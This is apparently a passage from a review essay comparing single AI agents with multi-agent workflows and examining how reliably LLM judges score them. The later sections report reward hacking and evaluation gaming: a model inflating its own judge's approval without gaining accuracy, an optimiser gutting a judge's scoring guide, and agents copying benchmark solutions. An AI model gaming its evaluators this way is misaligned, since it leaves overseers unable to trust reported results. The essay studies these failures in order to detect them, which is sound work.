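A single agent kept most of the benefit of a workflow, but OneFlow's largest saving came from designing shorter workflows, which cut the cost from $6.28 to $2.14. Merging the agents into one conversation saved another 43 cents.

The merged version did not always score as well. The score for AFlow's HotpotQA workflow fell from 72.1 to 68.4, far more than the variation between runs. The scores should have matched if the experiment had met the proposition's conditions, but it did not quite meet them, because the single agent added each new role's prompt to the end of the conversation and kept all the earlier ones. The extra text seems to have helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

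The costs for a single agent are also estimates. GPT-4o-mini is available only through a paid service, so the researchers calculated what a single agent would cost if the cache worked perfectly. They measured real caching with the open model Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval. With AFlow's workflow, a single agent solved 90.5% of the problems, against 86.8% for separate agents, and took 53.5 seconds per problem instead of 55.0. With OneFlow's workflow, it solved 87.4% against 87.0%, but took 4.8 seconds instead of 4.3. Caching made up for the single agent having about 40% more text to read, but did not make it clearly faster.

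The same approach also matched separate agents at lower cost on TravelPlanner, which requires tools and long plans. The evidence is therefore less limited to short questions, although this test also used GPT-4o-mini.

### What the argument leaves out

A single agent cannot replicate a workflow that mixes different base models, because one model cannot simulate another and different models cannot share a KV cache. In a small trial in the paper, AFlow designed workflows that mixed GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They averaged 79.5 and cost $6.40, while OneFlow's single GPT-4o-mini agent averaged 79.4 for $1.71. OneFlow's workflows with Haiku alone did slightly better, at 80.4, but cost $15.60. This was one automatic search over one pair of small models, and the researchers expect well-designed mixtures to be useful, for example by sending easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong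 model.

Some workflows also have a good reason to separate their agents. A reviewer that has not read the original reasoning is less likely to repeat its mistakes, and Anthropic has found that Claude tends to favour its own findings when it checks them. Separation matters for voting too. An agent that answers a question five times in the same conversation can see its earlier answers, so agreement among the five is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate attempts.

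The case for a single agent also omits parallel work. A single conversation advances one step at a time. If looking up a gene in the literature takes a minute, 20 agents working at once do about the same total work as one agent, but they finish 200 genes in ten minutes instead of more than three hours.

Finally, a long task may produce more text than one model can use well. The paper suggests replacing old parts of the conversation with summaries and maintains that the proposition still applies. This is true only when the single agent is compared with a workflow whose agents also read the summaries. The proposition does not guarantee that the summaries keep what matters.

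### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

Because of these omissions, we have to test when several agents do better than one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and MIT, ran the largest controlled comparison so far in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations.

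The arrangements differ in who communicates with whom:

- A single agent does everything in one loop.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and the system pastes their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- A centralised team has an orchestrator that divides the work, checks what comes back and combines it.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals and settle on an answer.
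- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange messages directly.

Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate with two kinds of team. For example, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
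| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across every kind of team and task was −0.3%, which obscures how much the results differed between them.

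Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts are largely separate. One agent can study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, before the orchestrator combines their findings. The single agent did these jobs one after another and explored each in too little depth. The team performed much better than the single agent with models from all three companies.

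The planning benchmark requires an agent to make objects in Minecraft, a building game. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents added only messages. Each action also changes which actions are possible next, so agents can do little in parallel.

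The results for fixing software and for command-line tasks are less certain. They come from 20 tasks per combination, and the margin of error on each success rate is about 20 percentage points. The other benchmarks had 50 to 100 tasks.

### Did both sides get the same computation?

Kim and colleagues say they matched compute, meaning that both sides could use the same amount of computation, and report an average of 4,800 tokens per task. Matching matters because a team of agents allowed more computation can win simply by making more attempts.

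The experiment does not seem to have equalised the computation actually used, judging by its other figures. Overall, the single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and the centralised team on 46.3%, but the single agent's success per token was about three times as high, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The single agent could also take at most ten steps, while a centralised team could take up to 45, with three agents taking three steps each in up to five rounds.

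The teams did worse at planning even with more computation, which makes those losses more convincing. Their gains in financial analysis are less convincing because some of the improvement may have come from reading more documents, which a single agent with a larger budget could also have done.

Larger teams make the budget problem worse. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows with the number of agents n as

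T = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, so doubling the team under a fixed budget leaves much less for each turn. The researchers conclude that with more than three or four agents, too little of the budget is left for reasoning, although an older Gemini model did best with a team of seven in one of their tests.

### Where the 45% threshold comes from

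The study found that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for other agents to fix, but coordinating them still adds overhead.

The figure comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the 260 results. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 · P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the equation predicts a loss.

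The 0.040 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the other number held fixed, that range puts the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

Another problem is that the 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark are not independent. The biologist's 6,000 muscle cells, which came from only six people, had the same problem. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the term behind the threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.105, which is no longer significant by the usual standard.

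They still call this saturation effect their most robust finding, because the term for the single agent's success rate stayed significant. But that term is positive, which indicates that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too. It does not show whether adding agents stops helping.

Some of the results also don't fit the 45% threshold. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone and 79% in centralised teams. On office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9% and decentralised teams did better. On command-line tasks, the single agent scored well below the threshold, but the centralised team did much worse than it did. A high single-agent score is a reason to doubt that a team will help, but the 45% figure is too uncertain to use as a rule.

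### Errors that spread through a team

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the run records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They cannot mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed on more than half of the tasks.

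The difference in final failures is much smaller. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Centralised teams failed at almost the same rate as single agents. In the regression, the measure of amplified errors did not significantly predict success once the other factors were included.

The advantage of checking is still plausible, since an independent team has nobody to notice when two agents contradict each other. Agents left out facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. However, an independent team that compared its answers or took a vote might have done better, so the experiment is stronger evidence that having no check is dangerous than that an orchestrator is needed. More coordination can also cause errors. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules, had a coordination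 failure rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

### A poor forecast that often picks the winner

The regression also predicts how well each arrangement will do. It explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among results left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). Yet it correctly predicts the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice.

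These figures are compatible because choosing between designs only requires ranking them correctly. If a single agent succeeds on 30% of tasks and a team on 40%, an equation that predicts 50% for the agent and 55% for the team is far off on both but still ranks the team higher.

The 87% applies to new combinations on the same six benchmarks. The equation had already been fitted to other models' results on those benchmarks, and each benchmark has a different number of tools, so the tool count partly identifies the benchmark. Predicting success rates on a benchmark left out of the fitting was much harder.

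Kim and colleagues also tried the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using the web-research benchmark. It wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, so a meta-agent that relied on it to choose a structure would have chosen badly each time. For GPT-5.2, it predicted that the hybrid team would score 56%, but that team scored 39%, while the centralised and decentralised teams both scored 48%.

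A simpler equation that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little to the forecast. For a new research task, it would be safer to test one agent and one team on a few examples than to calculate which should perform better.

The same study offers some evidence on mixing models, the case that OneFlow's proposition excludes. On web research, centralised teams that combined a strong and a weak model, or strong models from different companies, scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams built entirely from the stronger model. Decentralised mixtures scored 2 points higher. But most of the mixtures put a weaker model in some roles, so they are a poor test of combining models that are good at different things.

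### Making the benchmarks harder

Supporters of workflows argue that the benchmarks behind results like OneFlow's are too easy to show what a workflow can add. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at the tests used by 20 published methods for generating workflows. Of the 121 datasets, counting a dataset once for each method that used it, 85 contained single maths questions, short factual questions or small programming problems, which a competent agent can answer in one pass.

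They first compared a workflow with a single agent on questions about long documents, giving both the same computation budget. The single agent won, by 48.0% to 40.5% on one dataset and by 38.0% to 33.0% on a set of financial filings. They then made the tasks harder with a procedure called DataWright, which has three methods:

- It combines several questions about the same document into one task.
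- It combines several questions about different documents, so that a system has to match each question to its document.
- It hides the right document among others that cannot answer the question.

DataWright combines three or five questions into one task, or three or five documents in the last case. Each combined task's score is the average over its questions. On the hardened version of the first dataset, the workflow scored 51.6% and the single agent 12.3%.

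The reversal is striking, but the hardening favours a workflow because combining independent questions creates the kind of task that several agents can divide among themselves. The workflow's 51.6% is also close to the 48.0% that the single agent scored on the original questions, one at a time. The questions were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but much of the workflow's advantage may come from separating the questions that DataWright had combined. A simple loop that gives one agent each question in a fresh conversation might do almost as well, but Guo and colleagues do not report testing this.

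However, real tasks do arrive in bundles. A biologist may ask about 30 papers at once, and finding the right paper for each question is part of the job. The hardened tasks are therefore a reasonable test of whether a system can split up and route work, though they tell us less about whether it can reason through steps that depend on one another.

Guo and colleagues then ran a larger comparison covering documents, slides, charts, code, maths and finance. They built 44 test sets from 12 datasets and again gave both sides the same budget.

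| System | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent without tools | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| One agent with tools and written procedures | 20.7% | 30.8% |
| Untrained workflow | 32.1% | 47.5% |
| Workflow with a trained designer | 34.9% | 51.4% |

With the same model, an untrained workflow beat a single agent with tools by 11 to 17 points. Some of that lead may have come from the workflow designer's ability to add missing tools or agents to its library, rather than from the number of agents. In a separate test, this ability raised scores by 4.8 points over a fixed library.

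### Assigning blame within a workflow

The last two rows of the table come from FloWright, a system that Guo and colleagues built to train any of the models that design or run a workflow. It addresses the problem, also present in EvoMAS, that a single final score rewards or punishes every choice equally.

FloWright uses the record of each run to identify the steps that originally caused a failure. It then gives each role a credit of

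c = −|F| / |V|,

where V is the set of steps that the role was responsible for and F is the set of those steps that caused the failure. If a designer writes five steps and two of them are at fault, its credit is −2/5 = −0.4. If another model invented a tool for one of the sound steps, that model's credit is 0. This calculation needs no extra runs, whereas MAS² has to run several versions of a workflow to compare its choices.

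The credit is one of five parts of the reward. The other four measure whether the role's output has a readable format, whether its contribution is valid, whether the workflow produces an answer, and how correct that answer is. A model can therefore learn from a workflow that gave a wrong answer.

Training the 4-billion-parameter designer raised the average score by 2.8 points, mostly because of the check for valid contributions. Rewarding only the format and the answer gained less than 0.1 points, adding the validity check gained 2.1, and adding the role's credit gained another 0.7. The credit may be least useful in the cases that matter most to the biologist. When a step applies the wrong statistical test and returns a normal-looking result, the record may contain no obvious failure to attribute to a role.

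Training several roles together raised the gain to 5.0 points, which supports MetaAgent-X's finding that training only the designer is limiting. FloWright gained 4.2 points on eight datasets it had not trained on, after training on only four. These gains are smaller than the difference between a single agent and an untrained workflow, so on these tasks splitting up the work mattered more than learning to split it up well.

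### A single attempt against twenty calls

The 28,568 workflows in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* seem at first to be even stronger evidence for teams. They used only two small models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, but on some puzzles they easily beat the larger GPT-5.4 working alone. On a navigation puzzle described in words, GPT-5.4 scored 0.10, while the average workflow scored 0.89. On magic squares, where every row, column and diagonal must have the same sum, the scores were 0.03 and 0.36.

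However, GPT-5.4 answered each puzzle in one attempt, while a workflow could make up to 20 model calls. These puzzles require a solver to try something, notice a conflict and revise, so more calls should help even if the same agent makes all of them. A fair test of having several agents would let the single agent make up to 20 calls too. None of the systems had tools, although a short program can solve a magic square.

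The comparisons among workflows are more useful, because every workflow could make several calls. The researchers ran 1,701 searches, looked for features associated with high scores, and tested those features on searches they had set aside. Thirteen of the 26 puzzles had results regular enough for this analysis.

Workflows in which several agents worked separately and then combined their results once scored a median of 0.045 lower on the new searches. That fits the poor results of independent teams in the study by Kim and colleagues. Workflows in which agents take turns reading and adding to a shared memory kept their advantage on the new searches, with a median of 0.135. This pattern performed best and is also the most like OneFlow's single agent, since every step reads the whole record and continues from it.

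Detailed prompts mattered about as much as the connections between agents. Workflows with prompts longer than the median scored 0.118 higher. Length itself may not be the cause, but a difference in scores between one agent and several could easily come from one side having better instructions. Kim and colleagues avoided this by using the same prompts throughout, but this meant they didn't tune the prompts to any arrangement of agents.

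### How old models affect the comparison

Every model in these comparisons is now well behind the best. OneFlow's main results come from GPT-4o-mini, with further tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen-3 8B. The strongest models in the main Google and MIT experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The workflow corpus used newer models, but every agent ran on a small one. FloWright's comparison with a single agent used models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, which have far more trouble with several long documents than a leading model.

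OneFlow's proposition holds for a model of any strength, because it is about equal inputs giving equal outputs. The measured gains from workflows are more likely to change with model strength. A stronger model can process more of a task at once and detect more of its own mistakes, so there is less reason to add other agents. A workflow that helps a small model handle five documents may do nothing for a model that can read all five at once.

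The evidence from newer models is mixed. In the web-research test of GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini 3 models, the best team beat the single agent each time, by 48% to 45%, 50% to 36% and 48% to 34%. The comparison slightly favours the teams, because the best of four arrangements was chosen after the results were known, and each score comes from about 100 questions. Still, there is no sign that teams had stopped being useful for web research. People also give stronger models larger tasks, so the point at which a single agent struggles keeps moving.

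### When several agents help

The results conflict less once tasks are sorted by whether their parts depend on one another. Teams did well at financial analysis and on DataWright's bundles, where agents could work on separate parts and combine them later. They did badly at planning in Minecraft, where each action depended on the one before.

The amount of material matters too. One agent won when it had a single document and a single question, but lost when there were several of each. Anthropic gives a similar reason for adding workflows to Claude Code. It says that planning and doing all the work in one conversation is effective for many coding tasks, but can break down when a task is very long, highly parallel or tightly structured, or needs its results challenged. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* gives examples such as searching a whole service for bugs or changing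 hundreds of files. Anthropic is describing its own product, but its account matches the pattern in the experiments.

A workflow can be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Anthropic also recommends one when a user wants the coordination written as a script they can read and rerun. A laboratory that has to explain exactly how it reached a result might value such a script more than a few extra points on a benchmark. A single agent could still carry out every step in the script.

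A single agent suits most of the biologist's analysis. The data must be loaded before the comparison can start, the interpretation needs the comparison's result, and ordinary code can handle a table of 20,000 genes by 40 samples. Passing the work between three agents would mainly create chances to lose the group labels. More agents could help with two jobs. Looking up 200 genes in the literature splits naturally into parallel searches, and a separate agent that receives the data and the question, but not the first agent's reasoning, could check whether the statistical test was the right one.

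## Whether a workflow can be scored when the right answer is unknown

Nearly all the comparisons between workflows and single agents used questions with known answers. The biologist has no known answers for the muscle samples, so a meta-agent would probably have to score its workflows with a model judge. Mimosa is a good test of this approach because it designs workflows for scientific tasks and uses a model judge to choose between them, and its developers separately checked its results against known answers.

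### How Mimosa scores its own work

For each task, Mimosa's orchestrator finds the available tools and writes a workflow. The executors run it, and a judge reads the record of the run along with the workflow's code. The judge gives four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Goal alignment (g):** whether the run achieved its objective and completed every step.
- **Collaboration (c):** whether the agents passed data correctly and coped with failures.
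- **Output quality (q):** whether the output is complete and well formatted.
- **Answer plausibility (a):** whether the answer is consistent and makes sense in its field.

The overall score is the average, J = (g + c + q + a)/4. The orchestrator then makes one change to the best workflow so far. It may rewrite an agent's prompt, add or remove an agent, or redirect a connection. Mimosa runs the new version and keeps it if J rises. The search ends when J reaches 0.9 or after ten rounds.

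Only plausibility comes close to measuring whether the answer is right, and it counts for a quarter of the score. A workflow with full marks on the other three criteria needs only 0.6 for plausibility to reach 0.9, which ends the search. The judge prompt printed in *Mimosa Framework* is an even weaker test of correctness, because it includes plausibility only when someone supplies the correct answer. Without that answer, a complete and tidy gene list from the wrong statistical test could score close to 1. AgentCo-op avoids relying on a single score partly for this reason.

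### What happened on ScienceAgentBench

ScienceAgentBench has 102 data-analysis tasks from 44 published papers in bioinformatics, chemistry, geography and psychology. A program for each task compares the output with a reference result. Mimosa's developers tested three models as executors in all three set-ups, with these success rates and costs per task:

| Executor | One agent | First workflow | After refinement |
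|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.2% ($0.05) | 32.4% ($0.38) | 43.1% ($1.70) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8% ($1.46) | 31.3% ($2.20) | 30.3% ($7.80) |
| GPT-4o | 3.8% ($0.56) | 18.6% ($1.00) | 21.6% ($3.50) |

With DeepSeek, the refined workflows solved 44 tasks and the single agent solved 39. The standard error of the higher figure is

√(0.431 × 0.569 / 102) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 points, and the lower figure's is about the same. Comparing the two task by task would be more precise, since both attempted the same tasks. But even if the refined workflows solved everything the single agent did plus five more, five differences would all fall on the same side by luck about 6% of the time. Each figure also comes from one run, and a second run could easily change a few tasks. For this uncertain gain, the refined workflows cost 34 times as much.

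With DeepSeek, refinement solved 11 more tasks than the first workflows, but six of those only made up for what the first workflows had lost. With Haiku, refinement more than tripled the cost and solved about one task fewer.

The improvement from one agent to a workflow looks much larger for Haiku and GPT-4o, but software setup may explain a lot of it. Mimosa's agents have to install the programs they need, while the benchmark's published results come from computers where everything is already installed. Under those easier conditions, and with the best of three attempts counted, GPT-4o alone solved 22.6% of tasks, slightly more than Mimosa's refined workflows did with the same model. In Mimosa's single-agent test, GPT-4o often failed to format its code correctly. One log shows it at step 187, after 5.5 million tokens of input, printing advice to contact platform support. A workflow could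 score higher by avoiding such problems without being any better at science. The first and refined workflows ran under the same conditions, so the comparison between them doesn't have this problem.

The judge's scores rose on average through the first eight rounds, which *Mimosa Framework* presents as evidence that the workflows improved. But the same scores also determined which workflows were kept. The developers had both a judge score and a correct-or-incorrect result for each task, yet left the relationship between the two for future work. The most useful number for the biologist would be how many of the workflows that scored above 0.9 were right.

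Claude Opus 4.5 both wrote the workflow code and read it as the judge. The developers say they don't know whether this reinforces the model's own habits. Mimosa can also start from an old workflow when a new task's description is similar enough to the old one, but no pair of tasks in the benchmark met its similarity threshold. The results therefore cover only the refinement of new workflows and don't show whether Mimosa can learn from past ones.

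### How luck inflates the best score

Selection distorts scores even when there is an answer key. Suppose a search tries 20 workflows on 33 validation questions, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 80%. (A fifth of HumanEval, the share AFlow sets aside, is 33 questions.) The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 33) ≈ 0.070,

or 7 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, and 1.87 × 7 ≈ 13. The winner would therefore appear to be about 93% accurate without being any better than the others.

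The real effect is usually smaller because every workflow answers the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, which gives no workflow an advantage. If ρ is the correlation between two workflows' results on the same question, the winner's expected lead shrinks to 13 × √(1 − ρ) points, or 6.5 points at ρ = 0.75. Small edits to a workflow should leave most of its answers unchanged, so ρ is often high.

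*Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured how much choosing by test score inflates the result in automated searches for ordinary machine-learning models. With up to 80 candidates, the inflation averaged 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a standard formula allowed for.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found that small question sets can produce much bigger errors. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models write four new versions of their own instructions in each round and keep the best one if it beat the current version. After 20 rounds with the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, most rewrites made the instructions worse, so there were many chances for a lucky score to pass as an improvement. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used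 prompt optimiser, from an already strong starting point. With 16 validation questions, the reported gains were 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

A search can reach a nearly perfect validation score without improving on new cases. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried 34 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from 32 tasks. The validation error, measured on six models, fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model that the agent had not seen rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

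Scoring the winner on fresh questions removes this bias. Its good luck was with the validation questions, so its expected score on new ones is its true accuracy. Hu and Tang scored only the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, which removed the average overstatement, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Rescoring corrects the reported gain but does not make the search choose better. It also works only if the new questions play no part in the choice. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that test scores influenced how Agent Laboratory, an automated research system, chose between candidates, even when those scores conflicted with the validation scores.

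Mimosa has the same problem with a single task. Suppose ten workflows are equally good, but their judge scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten scores would then be about 0.08 above the average. Mimosa does not rerun the leading workflow, so later versions have to beat its score even if that score was lucky. The biologist could rerun the winner to remove this luck, but that would not correct a judge that consistently approves the wrong kind of answer.

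### How often judges agree with experts

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who approve most things will often agree by accident. If a judge and an expert each approve 80% of outputs at random, they agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two agreed on 84% of outputs, κ would be 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

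Judges do well when success is concrete. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, reports that its judge agreed with people on 97 of 100 runs (κ = 0.94). Some scientific outputs are also easy enough to check. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judges agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

Assessing evidence and methods is harder. *EVIDENT* (2026) found that people and judges rarely disagreed about whether an agent had finished its task, but disagreed more often about whether it had evidence for its answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) asked agents to explain parts of a neural network. Judges agreed well with people on the final explanations (κ of 0.75 and 0.86), but less well on whether the agents' plans for testing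 them were sound (0.48). The biologist's main worry, whether the test suits the data, is closer to judging a plan than judging an explanation.

Agreement was lower still for whole research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans for 100 research goals. The majority view of three leading models agreed with the experts' consensus at a κ of only 0.297. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which covers experiment planning, the judge's scores correlated at 0.41 and 0.54 with those of two experts, whose scores correlated at 0.73 with each other. That comparison used 60 runs, and the margins of error overlap.

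Experts sometimes disagree as well. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared reports written by automated research systems. Its judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 58% of the time, but with only ten pairs of reports, this is weak evidence that the judge was better. *LitReview Arena* (2026) tested AI-written literature reviews and found that two judge models matched the experts poorly on some measures. Disagreement between experts cannot explain this, because they agreed with one another on overall usefulness 86% of the time. The two judges agreed with each other on every measure, probably because both favoured polished writing, so agreement between judges is not good evidence that they are right.

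A judge's reliability can also vary by subject. *CLIMATEAGENT* (2025) describes a multi-agent system for climate research. Its judge's scores were within about half a point of an expert's in five areas but differed by 1.9 points on atmospheric rivers, where the tasks had stricter requirements for maps and figures.

The most dangerous case for a meta-agent is a failed run that looks successful. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could tell such runs from real successes. On one benchmark, no judge ranked a pair of runs, one of each kind, correctly more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished. Mimosa's judge also reads the whole record of a run, so an extra agent could raise the score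 by making the run look more thorough.

Many judges also favour their own model's writing, but not all do. *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% on one dataset, where a negative figure means that a model underrated its own answers. These figures come from comparing each judge with other judges, which cannot fully separate bias from quality. A strong model may give its own answers high scores because they are good, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the model's scores with trusted ratings of the same answers.

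### Optimising for the judge

*iOSWorld* (2026) found that a judge of phone agents was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69. Such errors nearly cancel in an average over many runs, but not in a search, because workflows that benefit from lenient errors are more likely to be selected.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far this can go. A small Qwen model answered school maths problems without showing its working, judged its own answers and trained on the ones it approved. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed near 20%. The relationship is

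approval rate = A(1 − m) + (1 − A)f,

where A is accuracy, m is the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Training left A almost unchanged but raised f from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not become inflated.

By this formula, approval can exceed accuracy (A) by at most 1 − A, so the gap can be largest on tasks that a system usually gets wrong. When the models reasoned step by step and were right on 76% to 88% of the problems, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Mimosa's best success rate on ScienceAgentBench was 43%, so its gap could be as large as 57 points.

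The effect doesn't require any training. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let the judge choose. Going from one candidate to 16 widened the gap between the judge's approval rate and the success rate from 20 points to 59, while the chosen programs passed the hidden tests about as often as before (29% against 27%). A workflow search does much the same when it generates candidates and keeps the judge's favourite. These experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. A stronger judge should make fewer mistakes, but a stronger designer may also produce errors that are harder for the judge to spot.

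Optimising for a judge's scores can still improve a model up to a point. Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, using a copy of the original model as the judge, which scored the plans against requirements taken from published papers. This judge's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from a stronger judge's. Experts preferred plans from the step-100 version to the original model's 70% of the time, but considered them less feasible. The judge used in training had been poor at detecting unnecessary cost and effort, so training had not discouraged either.

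*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a search similar to Mimosa's on command-line tasks. A meta-agent repeatedly revised the prompts, tools and control code around a model. Without tests to guide it, the final design averaged 67.4%, slightly below the starting design's 68.2%. Making five attempts with the starting design and letting the model pick one averaged 72.3%, using the same number of attempts as the search. Even with tests, a design tuned on some tasks scored 63.2% on others, the same as before tuning.

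The same approach worked much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that give detailed feedback as an agent plays. Letting the agent revise its own tools, memory and procedures raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5. This kind of redesign seems to need feedback from outside the model. A gene-expression dataset doesn't provide that by itself, so the biologist has to create some.

### Comparing the remedies

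The simplest change to Mimosa would be to use a different model as the judge. This should reduce any preference for the designer's style, but it does little about mistakes that models share. After training, Zhou gave the maths answers to judges from three model families and counted an answer as approved only if all three accepted it, yet 55% of the wrong answers were still approved.

A judge told to recompute each answer still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, but a judge that had to write down its own answer before comparing accepted about 1%. This only helps if the judge can solve the problem. For the smallest judge in the coding experiment, answering first made the gap slightly worse. For the biologist, a second agent could produce its own gene list from the raw data before seeing the first one. This would catch scrambled labels, but not a statistical mistake that both agents make. An interpretation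 can't be checked this way because it has no single answer to match.

Executable tests are less easily swayed by persuasive output. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes 97 scientific tasks with programs that check the numbers, the files and whether the outputs agree with one another. The best systems passed every check on only 20.6% of the tasks. But someone has to write such tests, and they contain mistakes too. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic checks with expert labels on more than 1,300 web-agent runs and found that fixed rules rejected many valid runs. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) audited ScienceAgentBench, and its creators confirmed 12 defects, which is more than the five-task gap between Mimosa's best result and a single agent's.

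Known answers can also leak. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined 494 runs on a science benchmark and flagged 67% of them, mostly because the agent had found and copied the source paper's solution.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, plants cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. He also lets the judge reject a change that passes mechanical checks, but not approve one that fails them. He adopted this rule after an optimiser had tried to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One edit replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with placeholder text. The judge stopped giving ratings, the software filled in a 3 each time, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 happened to be close to the human ratings. The system adopted the broken version, which a check for missing ratings would have blocked.

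The biologist can test a workflow without knowing which genes matter. In the example of six people with 1,000 cells each, the workflow wrongly treated every cell as independent and found a gene that differed by 0.4 between the groups. There are nine other ways to split six people into two groups of three, and each mixes people with and without the disease. If the disease caused the difference, it should shrink to about a third in these mixed groups. Instead, the faulty test finds the gene significant in five of the nine, even after correction for 20,000 genes, and in two of them the difference is larger than the original. A program could run this check on every candidate workflow and reveal an error that passed the contract. To test whether a workflow misses real differences, the program could artificially raise the activity of some genes and count how many the workflow finds. Neither check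 tests whether the written interpretation is sound.

Experts can judge the interpretation, but their time is scarce. Goel and colleagues assigned three experts to each of their 100 research goals, for 45 minutes each. This took 225 hours, so they did it only once, at the end. Reviewing a random sample of 30 runs gives a success rate with a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. That is too imprecise to choose between two similar workflows, but precise enough to expose a judge that approves 94% of answers when only 20% are right. The biologist would therefore learn more by asking experts to check the judge than to choose between workflows. The sample should include some of the judge's highest-scoring runs, because the search will favour any that were scored highly by mistake.

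## Whether a meta-agent responds correctly to failures and unexpected results

A meta-agent that redesigns a workflow during a task has to notice when something goes wrong and decide what to change, usually with less information than a judge has at the end. Long workflows need this ability because small error rates compound. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed in 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of runs. A check after each step that catches and fixes 80% of the errors cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, so all ten steps succeed in 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of runs.

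Checks also raise false alarms. If the check spoils a share f of the correct steps by "fixing" them, each step ends up right with probability

0.95(1 − f) + 0.05 × 0.8.

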